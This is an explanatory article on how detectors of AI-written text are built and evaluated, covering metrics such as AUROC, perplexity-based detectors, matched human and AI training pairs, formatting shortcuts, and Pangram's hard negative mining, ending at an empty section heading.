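# Training Detectors of AI-Written Text on AI-Generated Text

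## How classifiers learn to recognise AI-written text

A detector of AI-written text is a program that estimates, from the words alone, whether a person or a language model wrote a document. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT write their answers by repeating that prediction. Teachers run student essays through detectors. Website operators can use them against fake reviews and automated accounts, and AI developers can use them to keep machine-written text out of the training data for their next model. Detectors have to work without watermarks, the hidden statistical signals that some companies plant in their models' text, because watermarking needs the cooperation of whoever runs the model.

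Most commercial detectors are classifiers. Their developers collect many human-written documents, have language models generate many more, and train a network to tell the two groups apart. They can then add the texts that the network misclassifies to the training set and train again. In adversarial training, developers systematically search for or create text that defeats the detector, and train on it.

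### From a score to a label

A detector gives each text a single numerical score. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, write the detector as a function D that assigns a text s the score D(s). The user labels the text "AI" if its score is at or above a chosen threshold and "human" if it is below. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also mislabels more human writing as AI.

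Suppose a tester runs a detector on 1,000 texts of each kind and counts the labels (the numbers are invented).

| | Labelled AI | Labelled human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| AI texts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of human texts wrongly labelled as AI, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of AI texts correctly labelled, here 90%. How far a teacher can trust a flag also depends on how many of the essays are AI-written. If 200 of 10,000 essays came from a chatbot, this detector would flag 180 of them, along with 98 of the 9,800 human-written essays, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

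The detection rate and the false positive rate both change with the threshold, so researchers who want one number that does not depend on it report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher AI score than a randomly chosen human text. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

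A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless in practice. For example, a detector that ranks 98% of human texts below every AI text and the other 2% above every AI text has an AUROC of 0.98. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, it catches no AI texts, because any threshold that strict is above all their scores. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, found that AUROC often had no correlation with the detection rate once they held false positives below 1%. They argue that wrongly accusing a person is usually the worst error a detector can make, and they report detection rates at a false positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, use a less strict limit. They set each detector's threshold to give 1% false positives and then compare recall, so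 that a loose threshold cannot inflate the result.

### Measuring predictability instead of training

Not every detector needs training on labelled examples. A zero-shot detector takes an existing language model and measures how predictable a text is to it. The usual measure is perplexity. The model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or a piece of one), given everything before it, and the detector averages the negative logarithms over the L tokens of the text:

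log-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ log P(token i | tokens before it)

If the model gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Language models tend to pick words to which they assign high probability, so their own output has low perplexity, while human writing is less predictable and scores higher. A detector based on perplexity is appealing because it needs no training data and carries over easily to a new model.

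Perplexity alone is an unreliable signal, because people also write predictable text and models can write surprising text. Hans and colleagues give the example of a chatbot asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is unsurprising given the request, but a detector has only the answer, and the pairing of "capybara" and "astrophysicist" raises the perplexity enough for the text to pass as human. Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by dividing the text's log-perplexity by a measure of how surprising one language model's predictions are to another on the same passage. It detected over 90% of ChatGPT's output in several collections of documents, at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

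Even the corrected measure misclassifies some famous old texts. The Declaration of Independence appears so often in a language model's training data that the model nearly memorises it. Each next word is then easy to predict, which a perplexity detector treats as a sign of machine authorship. Binoculars classifies text scoring below about 0.9 as machine-written, and it gave the US Constitution 0.76. Hans and colleagues tested eleven famous texts, and three were classified as machine-written. They partly defend this result because a language model might well produce a text it has memorised. That reasoning is acceptable for a plagiarism checker, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know who wrote the text.

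Plain prose by living writers runs into the same difficulty. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven widely used detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of them as AI, against about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had markedly lower perplexity than the rest, probably because writers with smaller vocabularies more often pick the expected word. The samples were small. The detectors also included trained classifiers as well as perplexity measures, so the whole 61% cannot be attributed to perplexity.

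Later results support that caution, and the 61% figure describes only the detectors of early 2023. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran the same TOEFL essays through a newer commercial detector and got 23% false positives, which is still far too many. Its scores barely correlated with how predictable each essay was, so something else caused the remaining errors. In Czech, they found no systematic bias against non-native writers. Learners of Czech make enough grammatical mistakes that their essays are less predictable than those of native schoolchildren. Emi and Spero, who run the detection company Pangram Labs, kept the 91 TOEFL essays out of their training data and report no false positives on them. Binoculars, which needs no training, correctly classified 99.67% of another set of learners' essays.

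### What the classifier learns

To build a trained detector, developers usually start from an existing language model and add a final layer that turns its internal representation of a text into a number p between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that AI wrote it. Each training text carries a label y, which is 1 for AI and 0 for human. The logistic loss measures how wrong the estimate is:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

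Only one of the two terms applies to any given text. An AI text with p = 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, one with p = 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with p = 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Training gradually adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. Confident mistakes change the weights far more than easy successes, which barely change them, so a half-trained detector can learn more from a handful of difficult texts than from a great many ordinary ones.

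With equal numbers of human and AI texts, the lowest possible average loss comes from setting

p(s) = f_AI(s) / (f_AI(s) + f_human(s))

where f_AI(s) and f_human(s) are the probabilities of text s in the two collections. A perplexity detector works from the predictability of the text alone. A trained classifier learns a comparison: how much more common is writing like this in the AI collection than in the human one? Pangram gives this as the reason its product does not mistake historical documents for AI, and although that is a vendor describing its own goods, Al Ali and colleagues offer some independent support. Across two detectors that they trained themselves and the commercial one, they found only a very weak link between a text's score and its predictability.

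A classifier can learn the wrong distinction if its human and AI training texts differ in more than authorship. For example, if the human texts are restaurant reviews and the AI texts are school essays, a network can reach a tiny loss by detecting whether a text is about restaurants. Developers try to prevent this by training on pairs of human and AI texts that match in topic and length, so that authorship is the main difference left to learn.

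Even when a detector is trained on paired texts, a high score on familiar kinds of text is weak evidence that it will work on unfamiliar ones. Al Ali and colleagues trained a Czech language model on paired texts, mostly from newspapers and magazines, and it classified 99% of held-out texts of the same kind correctly. But it labelled as AI 66% of a set of university thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies labelled 80% of them as AI. On one set of children's essays, the language model's accuracy fell from 72% to 42% when the researchers replaced a rare kind of space character with an ordinary one. They suspect it had learned to associate rare characters with human authors. Much of the later work on detectors is an attempt to find the kinds of text that cause such errors before users do.

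### Early detectors, 2019 to 2023

Grover, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, was a language model that wrote news articles and, with some further training, could detect them. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained several classifiers, including Grover, on 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 human ones. Grover reached 92% accuracy on its own output, compared with 73% for the best of the other models and 50% for guessing. Accuracy was above 98% when the detector was larger than the generator (the language model that wrote the text) and below 81% when it was smaller.

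Zellers and colleagues suggest that Grover was good at detecting machine text because it could identify the point at which the generator cut off unlikely words. A model that samples freely from its whole vocabulary starts to produce odd prose, so developers exclude the least likely words at each step. People occasionally use those words. If the generator keeps only the top 96% of the probability, a human text of 100 words has less than a 2% chance of staying entirely within that range (0.96 to the hundredth power), while the machine's text always does.

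OpenAI, which released its language model GPT-2 with a detector in the same year, found instead that the best detector need not be the generator itself. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report about 95% accuracy on text from the largest GPT-2. They built the detector on RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, and it recognised GPT-2's output better than a GPT-2 of similar size did. They also tried a zero-shot method that put a threshold on the text's total probability. Its accuracy was 83 to 85%, compared with 93 to 97% on the same text for a simple classifier trained on the frequencies of words and word pairs. Detectors trained on text from a large GPT-2 also worked well on text from smaller versions, but those trained on smaller versions worked badly on larger ones, which suggested that detection would get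 harder as models grew.

OpenAI released a new classifier two months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the company trained it on pairs of human and AI texts on the same topic, with AI text from many models, and set the threshold to keep false positives low. On deliberately difficult English texts, it caught 26% of the AI writing and wrongly flagged 9% of the human writing. In a set of 1,000 such texts, 100 of them by AI, it would flag 26 correctly and 81 wrongly. OpenAI warned at launch that people could edit AI text to get past the classifier and that, although developers could retrain it on successful attacks, it was "unclear whether detection has an advantage in the long-term". The company withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023, citing its low accuracy.

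### The adversarial idea

The notion of training against an opponent comes from image generation. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed to train two networks at once. A generator G turns random noise z into a sample, such as a picture of a face. A discriminator D receives a mixture of real samples x and generated ones, and estimates the probability that each is real. They compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In symbols, the two networks play

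min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E stands for an average. The discriminator's half of this is the logistic loss with its sign reversed, and the discriminator is an ordinary classifier. Training alternates: some steps to improve D, then a step to move G towards samples that D takes for real. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with enough capacity and ideal training, the game ends when the generator reproduces the real data exactly and D can do no better than answer ½ every time.

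That outcome would be a failure for a detector of AI text. People who build a detector want the discriminator, which in a generative adversarial network is only a means of training the generator. They usually can't change the generator, because it belongs to another company or is already in use, so they treat it as frozen. The opponent therefore has to select or rewrite the generator's text before it reaches the detector.

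Developers have set up that opposition in three ways. In hard example mining, they run a partly trained detector over a large pool of documents and add the ones it misclassifies to the training set. Emi and Spero do this with human texts that their classifier labelled as AI, adding each with a newly generated AI counterpart. A second approach is to train on the output of existing rewriting tools. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) used commercial "humanizers", services that rewrite AI text so that it passes as human. These tools don't change as the detector improves. The third approach, which is closest to the 2014 design, replaces the fixed tool with a rewriter that is also trained. In *RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023), the rewriter receives a reward whenever the detector scores its output as human, and the detector trains on that output. Training alternates between the two while the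 original generator stays frozen.

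## Building matched pairs of human and AI text

Each of these approaches needs an initial training set before developers can look for the detector's mistakes. Developers usually build one in five steps. They collect human documents old enough to be free of AI text, have a language model write a counterpart to each, discard the failed counterparts, clean the human and AI texts in the same way, and divide the pairs between training and testing. A careless step can produce a detector that scores 99% in laboratory tests only because it has learned to count line breaks.

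### Collecting the human half

Developers mostly rely on a document's age as proof that a person wrote it. Emi and Spero used only datasets from 2021 or earlier, which gave them about 28 million documents. Epoch AI, a research group, was stricter with a much smaller collection for testing detectors. It used a coding agent to copy each passage from an archived source, such as a pre-2022 snapshot of a blog, and then check the wording and the publication date. With any cut-off, the human text becomes more dated every year.

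Old web pages seem to be free of AI text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared two detectors on 20,100 pages from its control period. An openly available detector flagged 1,593 pages. Pangram 4, a 2026 model from Emi and Spero's company, flagged two others. If the pages had contained much AI text, the two lists should have overlapped, so the open detector's flags were almost certainly errors.

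A large pool can still be unbalanced across domains. Emi and Spero had 15 million reviews and 7 million books, but only 23,000 pieces of student writing and 16,000 emails. A random sample would have been mostly reviews, with very few essays, so they aimed for about 40,000 texts per domain, counting human and AI texts together. Beyond that size, adding random pairs stopped helping, so they searched the rest of the pool for texts the detector misclassified.

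### One review and its mirror

Emi and Spero call the AI half of each matched pair a synthetic mirror. It has the same topic and type as one human document and about the same length. To make one for a review, they give the generator the name of the business, the star rating and the length. Suppose the original is this two-star review (invented for illustration):

> Stopped at Bellamy's Diner on the way back from my sister's. Waited twenty-five minutes for eggs and they came out cold. The waitress was lovely about it and took the coffee off the bill, so two stars instead of one. Toast was fine. Parking lot is a nightmare if you have a trailer, which we did. Wouldn't drive out of my way for it again.

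The website's record supplies the name and the rating, and a script counts 65 words. A developer who wants a closer match can also have a model extract the topic, here slow service and a cold breakfast. The generator gets those four facts and never sees the review itself. It might write:

> I had high hopes for Bellamy's Diner, but unfortunately my visit was a disappointment. Our breakfast took nearly half an hour to arrive, and the eggs came out cold. While the staff were friendly and apologetic, the overall experience fell short of expectations. The atmosphere is cozy and the prices are reasonable, so there is certainly potential here. With faster service, it could become a great local spot.

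Chatbots often put a line such as "Sure! Here is a two-star review" above the answer. Emi and Spero delete opening paragraphs that begin with such stock phrases. They also reject any text under 50 words, because it is usually a refusal. The AI review in this example has 68 words, close enough to the target of 65.

The remaining check is for copied passages. A script can search the human review for each of the mirror's 64 runs of five consecutive words. Here it finds no matches, and the longest shared run is "came out cold". If the developer had shown the generator the original as a style example, the mirror might have included "The waitress was lovely about it and took the coffee off the bill". A person wrote those 13 words, and labeling them as AI text would train the detector to flag human writing, so the developer should discard that mirror and generate another.

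Other kinds of documents need different methods for finding a topic. For a student essay, Emi and Spero first ask a model for a suitable title, then request an essay with that title and the same length as the original. Thorat (2026), in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, used a small model to infer a prompt that could have inspired each blog post or article.

### How much of the original to show the generator

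Generating new text from a topic gives the cleanest label, because the generator produces every word, but it also gives the examples that are easiest to classify. The mirror above is in a chatbot's default voice, and a classifier stops learning from reviews like it after very few examples.

Emi and Spero sometimes give the generator the opening sentences of a human document and ask it to continue. This brings the style closer to the original and makes the two texts harder to tell apart. But the resulting text starts with the human sentences, so a developer who wants accurate labels has to remove them.

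Rewriting the whole human text keeps the two texts closest in content, so the classifier has little chance to tell them apart by topic. But the ideas, and often some of the phrasing, are still the person's. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) leaves rewritten texts out of its audit of public datasets because they are closer to co-writing than to independent generation. A plain "AI" label fits these texts badly, and the graded labels described below suit them better.

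For several domains, Thorat used a compromise in which the generator imitated the style of a human text but wrote about a different subject. For economics abstracts, the generator was given one paper's abstract and wrote a new one for another paper's title. This only works if the generator imitates style well. One generator, Kimi-K2.5, did so poorly at this that Thorat kept its output only for restaurant and shop reviews.

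### Generators, domains and languages

A detector trained on one generator may learn patterns specific to that generator and miss text from others. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EditLens* with a detector that sorts texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. They trained it on output from three commercial models and measured macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes. The detector scored 0.904 on familiar material, 0.866 on emails, which were not in the training set, and 0.850 on text from Llama 3.3, a model not used in training. Emi and Spero report a much smaller problem: at a 1% false positive rate, their earlier detector caught at least 99.6% of the output of seven unfamiliar models. That detector had the easier task of separating wholly human text from wholly AI text.

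Variety within a domain matters too. *DACTYL* (Thorat and Caines, 2025) found that existing detectors were worse at spotting AI-written one-star reviews, news in the style of British outlets, and essays in the style of people learning English. Classifiers trained on its dataset, which includes all of these, closed much of the gap. A developer who asks only for "a review" or "a news article" will probably get the generator's typical review or article, and a detector trained on that text will be weakest on other kinds.

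Languages need the same treatment. The open detector in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* caught 36% of a set of non-English AI texts, while Pangram 4 caught 71%, so the open detector evidently missed many texts that were detectable. Even 71% is far below the 98% to 99.95% accuracy that Emi and Spero reported across seven languages in 2024. They had tested on mirrors of product reviews, encyclopedia articles and BBC news, made in much the same way as their training data.

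### Cleaning both halves and splitting the pairs

Human documents are taken from PDFs, web pages and old databases, while AI text comes from a company's server in tidy paragraphs. A network can learn this difference in formatting faster than it can learn anything about the prose. For their benchmark, Emi and Spero standardised whitespace and quotation marks, replaced unusual characters and removed emojis.

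Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined ten collections of scientific writing from six public resources and found that skipping this step can leave human and AI texts with different formatting. In three of the collections, the human texts were abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of papers, and kept the line breaks of the original files. The AI abstracts were mostly in long unbroken lines. In one collection, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with 2% of the AI ones. A rule that labels a text "human" if it has a double space would be 99% accurate in that collection.

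A neural network learns that rule quickly. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained RoBERTa, the same kind of network that OpenAI used for its GPT-2 detector, on the three arXiv collections. Its macro-F1 was at least 0.995 on texts from the same collection, but 0.333 on four cleanly formatted collections, which is the score for giving every text the same answer. When they standardised the formatting before training, the score on the clean collections rose to 0.652, which is still poor. Standardising removed the formatting shortcut, but the network then had to learn about writing from data that was not very good for that purpose.

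They also trained DeBERTa, whose tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) discards line breaks. DeBERTa therefore could not use that cue, and it scored between 0.69 and 0.77 on the same three collections. Anyone comparing the two networks on the raw benchmark would have chosen the wrong one as the better detector. Voznyuk and Grabovoy also tried giving less weight to examples that a formatting-only classifier already got right, but this worked less well than simple cleaning. On the arXiv collections, that classifier got nearly every example right, so the detector had almost nothing left to learn from and collapsed.

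The last step is to split the data into training and test sets, and both members of a pair have to go in the same set. If the human review of Bellamy's Diner is in the training set and its mirror is in the test set, the network may learn to associate the diner with human text and misclassify the mirror. If several generators wrote mirrors of the same review, having one in the training set can make the others look easier to detect than they are. Near-duplicates cause the same problem, although keeping them together lowered the scores by only about 0.005 in Voznyuk and Grabovoy's collections.

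### Shortcuts and the tests that expose them

A shortcut is any feature that separates the human texts from the AI texts in the training data without indicating who wrote them. Some shortcuts remain even after careful cleaning, so developers need tests that change or isolate one feature at a time.

| Shortcut | How it gets in | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The generator stops at its default length | Train a classifier on length alone; cut both kinds of text to the same length and score them again |
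| Stock openings | The filter misses a chatbot's introductory line | Delete the first sentence of each AI text and score it again |
| Line breaks and markup | Human and AI texts come from different software | Give AI texts the human line breaks without changing a word |
| Quotation marks | One half has curly marks, the other straight | Convert every text to one style and score it again |
| Topic | The generator chose its own subjects | Test on paired texts from a domain absent from training |

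Length was a serious problem in two of Voznyuk and Grabovoy's ten collections, where length alone gave an AUROC of about 0.78. Shortening texts is a less conclusive test. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) cut essays of about 300 words in stages to 50, and every detector got worse, but some of that drop is unavoidable because a shorter essay contains less evidence of any kind. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) recommends that detectors set a minimum length.

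The line-break test is more informative because the words stay identical. Voznyuk and Grabovoy re-wrapped AI abstracts to match the human formatting and, as a placebo, re-wrapped the same abstracts to match typical AI formatting. Beyond the placebo effect, the change reversed 42 to 58% of the correct AI labels from a public detector trained on ChatGPT answers, and 23 to 35% of those from OpenAI's GPT-2 detector. Neither detector was trained on these collections, so their sensitivity to line breaks came from elsewhere. The average score of RADAR, which Hu and colleagues trained against a rewriter, hardly changed. This is encouraging for adversarial training, but RADAR is only one detector, and it flagged only 23 to 33% of those abstracts before the change.

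Topic and vocabulary are harder to isolate. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) used SHAP, a method that estimates how far each word pushes a classifier's score up or down. Words such as "interested" and "questions" pushed two detectors towards "AI", probably because chatbots often close by inviting more questions. Names of particular people and places pushed them towards "human". Both detectors labelled an AI-generated news story about a fictional trial as human-written with near certainty, largely because of its invented judge and its courthouse. Details like those had mostly come from journalists in the training data. The paper also found a 17% false positive rate on Wikipedia articles.

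A detector should use an easy difference between human and AI text if it reflects a real difference in style. In three of Voznyuk and Grabovoy's collections, the formatting was clean, but a classifier based on word frequencies still separated human from AI abstracts almost perfectly. They attribute this to a real difference in style. In their formatting tests, a simple classifier that ignored the words was good at predicting which collections would expose a public detector's dependence on formatting, but it did not predict how badly a detector trained on each collection would do elsewhere.

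### Why merging datasets can make things worse

Thorat, who entered the 2026 round of PAN, an annual text analysis competition, under the team name DACTYL, warns that combining many datasets to keep any one's quirks from dominating can strengthen shortcuts. The warning comes from earlier work by Compton and colleagues in machine learning for healthcare, and Thorat did not test it directly. It could happen with Thorat's own data, in which the DACTYL collection is 17% AI text and another, MAGA-Bench, is 83%. After a simple merge, a classifier that only recognised which collection a text came from could label all DACTYL text human and all MAGA-Bench text AI, and be right about 83% of the time.

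Thorat also had reason to suspect the individual datasets. A tiny network with 4 million parameters reached an AUROC of 0.967 on RAID, a large public benchmark, and 0.99 on the original DACTYL test set. Such a small network probably relies on superficial features. Thorat then trained five small classifiers, each on a different dataset, and tested each on all five. The one trained on a dataset called DetectRL scored 0.98 on its own test set, 0.70 on DACTYL's and 0.64 on MAGA-Bench's. All five scored at least 0.97 on a set that paired AI text from one source with human posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The human and AI texts in that set therefore probably differ in more than authorship.

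Those five classifiers then voted on which texts to keep in the three datasets that transferred best. Each classifier scored a text several times with slightly different weights to get an average and a measure of how much the scores varied. It voted to reject the text if it got the label wrong and its scores varied little. It abstained if the variation was extremely small or extremely large, and otherwise voted to keep the text. Thorat kept texts with at least three votes to keep and no more than one to reject, which left 83 to 88% of each dataset.

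The best detector trained on the filtered data came second in the competition, and its underlying network had an AUROC of 0.994 on the competition's test set. Thorat reports no detector trained on the same merged data without the filter, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed. The filter may also remove useful examples, because a text that a classifier gets confidently wrong may be mislabelled or corrupted, or it may be the kind of difficult example that hard example mining tries to find.

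### Labelling text that people and AI wrote together

The texts described so far were written entirely by a human or entirely by an AI, but much real writing mixes the two. Thai and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the writing requests were for changes to the user's own text.

If a person writes one paragraph and a chatbot writes the next, a developer can label each word by its author. This doesn't work when a chatbot paraphrases a person's paragraph, because the ideas and their order came from the person even if the chatbot replaces every word. For such text, Thai and colleagues built EditLens, which estimates how much AI has edited a text on a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (AI-generated).

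The training labels come from comparing each text before and after editing. An existing network converts both versions into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and the cosine distance d between the two lists measures how far the edit moved the text. The label is then

label = 0 if d ≤ 0.03; (d − 0.03) / 0.12 if d is between 0.03 and 0.15; 1 if d ≥ 0.15

An edit that moves the text by 0.09 gets a label of 0.5. Thai and colleagues chose the lower limit by inspecting edits too slight to matter, such as an added comma. They chose the upper limit to separate the heaviest edits from full synthetic mirrors, which are never very far from the original because they share its topic. EditLens needs the original only to compute these labels, and in use it takes just the edited text as input. The best version sorts texts into four bands, and the program converts the band probabilities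 into a single score.

To check whether the distance matches readers' judgments, three people compared 100 pairs of edited texts and chose the more heavily edited one in each. Agreement among the three and the distance measure was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is decent, but judgments of individual texts could still often differ. EditLens seems to measure AI involvement rather than editing in general. One round of AI editing raised the score of a human text by 0.38 on average and lowered the score of an AI text by only 0.05. When people edited AI text, the score fell by 0.33.

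On a test set with all three kinds of text, EditLens was right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for GPTZero, a commercial rival. The test set was built the same way as EditLens's training data, so the comparison favours EditLens. It is also unclear which features EditLens uses. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that "notably" was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times. If EditLens depends heavily on words like these, it could become less accurate on text from new models that favour different words.

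A single score also doesn't show where the editing happened. A light polish throughout an essay and a complete rewrite of one paragraph can produce the same score. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word, then uses those scores to calculate how much of the text AI edited and how heavily. Its totals rank texts much as EditLens does, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.94. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) uses four categories and models the creator and the editor separately. It tries to identify the creator from the structure of the argument and the editor from the style of short units of text. In *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026) report progress on finding the boundaries between human and AI passages.

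The EditLens dataset is public for non-commercial use. According to Pangram, it has 60,000 texts for training, 2,400 for validation and 6,000 for testing, each human, AI-generated or AI-edited. The human texts come from news, creative writing, Amazon and Google reviews, and educational web pages. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the AI texts using 303 editing instructions, which Thai and colleagues split between training, validation and testing so that a detector could not score well by memorising them. Separate test sets cover emails and text from Llama 3.3, and another contains nearly 1,800 texts edited with the writing assistant Grammarly. Thai and colleagues say the main dataset cost roughly $530 to make.

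Pangram also released two small detectors trained on this data. They made almost no errors on texts from the main test set written entirely by humans or entirely by AI, but they wrongly flagged 5.5% and 9.9% of the 91 TOEFL essays as AI-written.

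## Retraining on the texts the detector gets wrong

Adding random matched pairs stopped improving Emi and Spero's classifiers at around 400,000 texts, and accuracy did not rise above 98% even with a million. If the same 2% error rate applied to human writing, a university checking 100,000 student-written essays would wrongly flag 2,000. A random sample contains few of the texts that cause such errors, so developers search for them or make them.

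### Why more random pairs stop helping

A detector's network first computes an unbounded number z and then converts it into the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z). During training, the network changes its weights in proportion to the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. With the logistic loss, each text's contribution to the gradient depends on its error in a simple way:

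d(loss)/dz = p − y

An AI text (y = 1) that the network scores at 0.999 contributes −0.001. A human text (y = 0) that it scores at 0.95 contributes 0.95, which is 950 times as large in magnitude.

Suppose a network trains on a batch of 24 texts and gives each one's correct label a probability of 0.999. The average loss is 0.001, and the weights hardly move. If one of the 24 is instead a human text that the network gives a 0.95 probability of being AI-written, its loss of 3.0 raises the average to about 0.13, more than a hundred times higher. Emi, Spero and Masrour (2025) report this pattern in *Pangram at GenAI Detection Task 3*, where several batches in a row had almost no loss and then a single batch had a very large one. They had to use small steps and cap the size of the gradient to keep training stable.

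Emi and Spero hypothesize that this happens because most texts are trivially easy to classify. Many AI texts contain obvious giveaways, and many human reviews are much alike, so the network learns all it can from each kind after a few examples. The number of difficult texts in a random sample grows only in proportion to the sample's size. At an error rate of 2%, 100,000 random human documents would include about 2,000 that the detector gets wrong, and a developer who mirrored the whole sample would pay to generate 98,000 counterparts of little value. Running the detector first to find the errors is much cheaper, because scoring a document costs far less than generating one.

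### Pangram's mining loop

Emi and Spero call their method "hard negative mining with synthetic mirrors". Hard negative mining comes from computer vision, where most of an image is background and a network looking for objects soon stops learning from it. In text detection, the "negatives" are human documents, and the hard ones are those that the detector labels as AI. The loop works as follows:

1. Draw a random starting set of 360,000 texts in matched pairs, 40,000 from each of nine domains.
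2. Train a classifier on this set until it stops improving.
3. Run the classifier over the pool of human documents and record every one that it labels as AI.
4. Choose up to 10,000 of these false positives at random from each of eight domains.
5. Generate an AI mirror of each and add both texts to the training set.
6. Train again on the enlarged set, and repeat from step 3 for as long as each new model is better than the last.

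Emi and Spero mine about 24 million of the pool's 28 million documents and set aside the rest to measure false positives. A full round adds 80,000 human texts and 80,000 mirrors. The starting set stays in the training data, which should keep the network from forgetting how to classify ordinary texts.

Some domains produce too few false positives to fill their quota. The first classifier wrongly flagged 0.55% of news articles, so the half-million articles in the pool would yield at most about 2,750. Emi and Spero skipped student writing because they had too few examples. The method works best where human text is plentiful, which is a limitation for a product that schools use.

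The loop also depends on correct labels, because it would collect any AI text mislabelled as human along with the detector's real mistakes. That risk is small with documents old enough to predate chatbots. For example, the old web pages that the open detector in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* wrongly flagged could serve as hard examples straight away.

### Why each human text needs a mirror

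Adding the misclassified human texts without their mirrors could cause problems, as a small retraining round with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a developer trains a detector on 2,000 human hotel reviews and 2,000 AI ones. Chatbots often write tidy reviews with one compliment, one complaint and a polite recommendation. This describes 380 of the AI reviews and 20 of the human ones. If the detector has learned no other way to tell these reviews apart, the best score it can give them is the share that are AI, 380/400 or 0.95. The developer then scans 50,000 human reviews. One in a hundred is tidy, so the detector wrongly flags 500, and the developer picks 400 of them for retraining.

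| Training set | Tidy human reviews | Tidy AI reviews | Best score from tidiness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 20 | 380 | 0.95 |
| With 400 false positives added | 420 | 380 | 0.475 |
| With 400 false positives and 400 mirrors added | 420 | 780 | 0.65 |

Adding only the human reviews to the training data pushes the score of tidy reviews below a threshold of 0.5. The false positives disappear, but the detector now labels every tidy review as human, including the 19% of AI reviews that are tidy.

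With the mirrors added too, tidiness becomes a weak clue, and the network can't get a low loss from it. The total loss on tidy reviews rises from about 79 in the starting set to about 777, so the gradient is large again. To reduce the loss, the network has to find another difference between tidy reviews by guests and those by chatbots. A guest might mention a broken lift or a particular receptionist. Until the network finds such a difference, it still flags tidy human reviews because of the 0.65 score, so the mirrors help only if the two kinds of text differ. Emi and Spero report no run without mirrors, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

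### False positives before and after mining

Emi and Spero measured false positives on the documents they had set aside.

| Domain | First classifier | After mining |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 5.34% | 0.05% |
| Questions and answers | 2.52% | 0.009% |
| Reviews | 1.81% | 0.02% |
| Scientific papers | 1.54% | 0.04% |
| English learners' writing | 1.44% | 0.01% |
| News | 0.55% | 0.001% |
| Student writing (not mined) | 0.75% | 0.04% |
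| All domains, weighted | 2.29% | 0.02% |

In the mined domains, the reduction ranged from about 40-fold for scientific papers to 550-fold for news. Because the test documents were never available for mining, the detector can't have memorised them. Emi and Spero's table shows that the rate on student writing also fell, although they write in the text that it did not change.

These figures probably overstate the detector's accuracy, because the test documents come from the same sources as the mined ones and are likely to contain the same kinds of difficult text. On a separate benchmark of 1,976 documents, some of which Emi and Spero copied by hand from websites, the detector's false positive rate was about a third of the 2% they report for GPTZero, or roughly 0.7%. They don't report detection rates before and after mining, so readers can't tell from the table whether the detector missed more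 AI text after mining. But the finished detector caught more than 97% of the text from every generator in the benchmark at a 1% false positive rate, which rules out a severe loss of detection.

Email provided a harder test. Public collections of email are scarce because of the personal information in them, and Emi and Spero kept all email out of training for this experiment. They then ran the detector on the messages of executives at Enron, an energy company whose internal email became public after its collapse. The mined detector wrongly flagged 0.8% of the messages and missed about 2% of the AI counterparts. GPTZero and another commercial detector, Originality, each had a false positive rate of at least 2%. Before mining, the classifier's rate on email had been 6.6%, so difficult examples from reviews, books and other domains had helped with a kind of text that was not in the training set.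 (The same report's table gives 0.00% for email after mining. The higher figure is the safer one to rely on.)

Emi and Spero next retrained the detector on all the Enron email except 1,000 messages, and it made no errors on those. With zero errors in 1,000 independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The test messages also came from the same company as the training messages, and presumably often from the same people. The result shows that training on text from a domain can remove most of the errors there, but it is weak evidence about email from other workplaces.

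### Mining the AI texts that a detector misses

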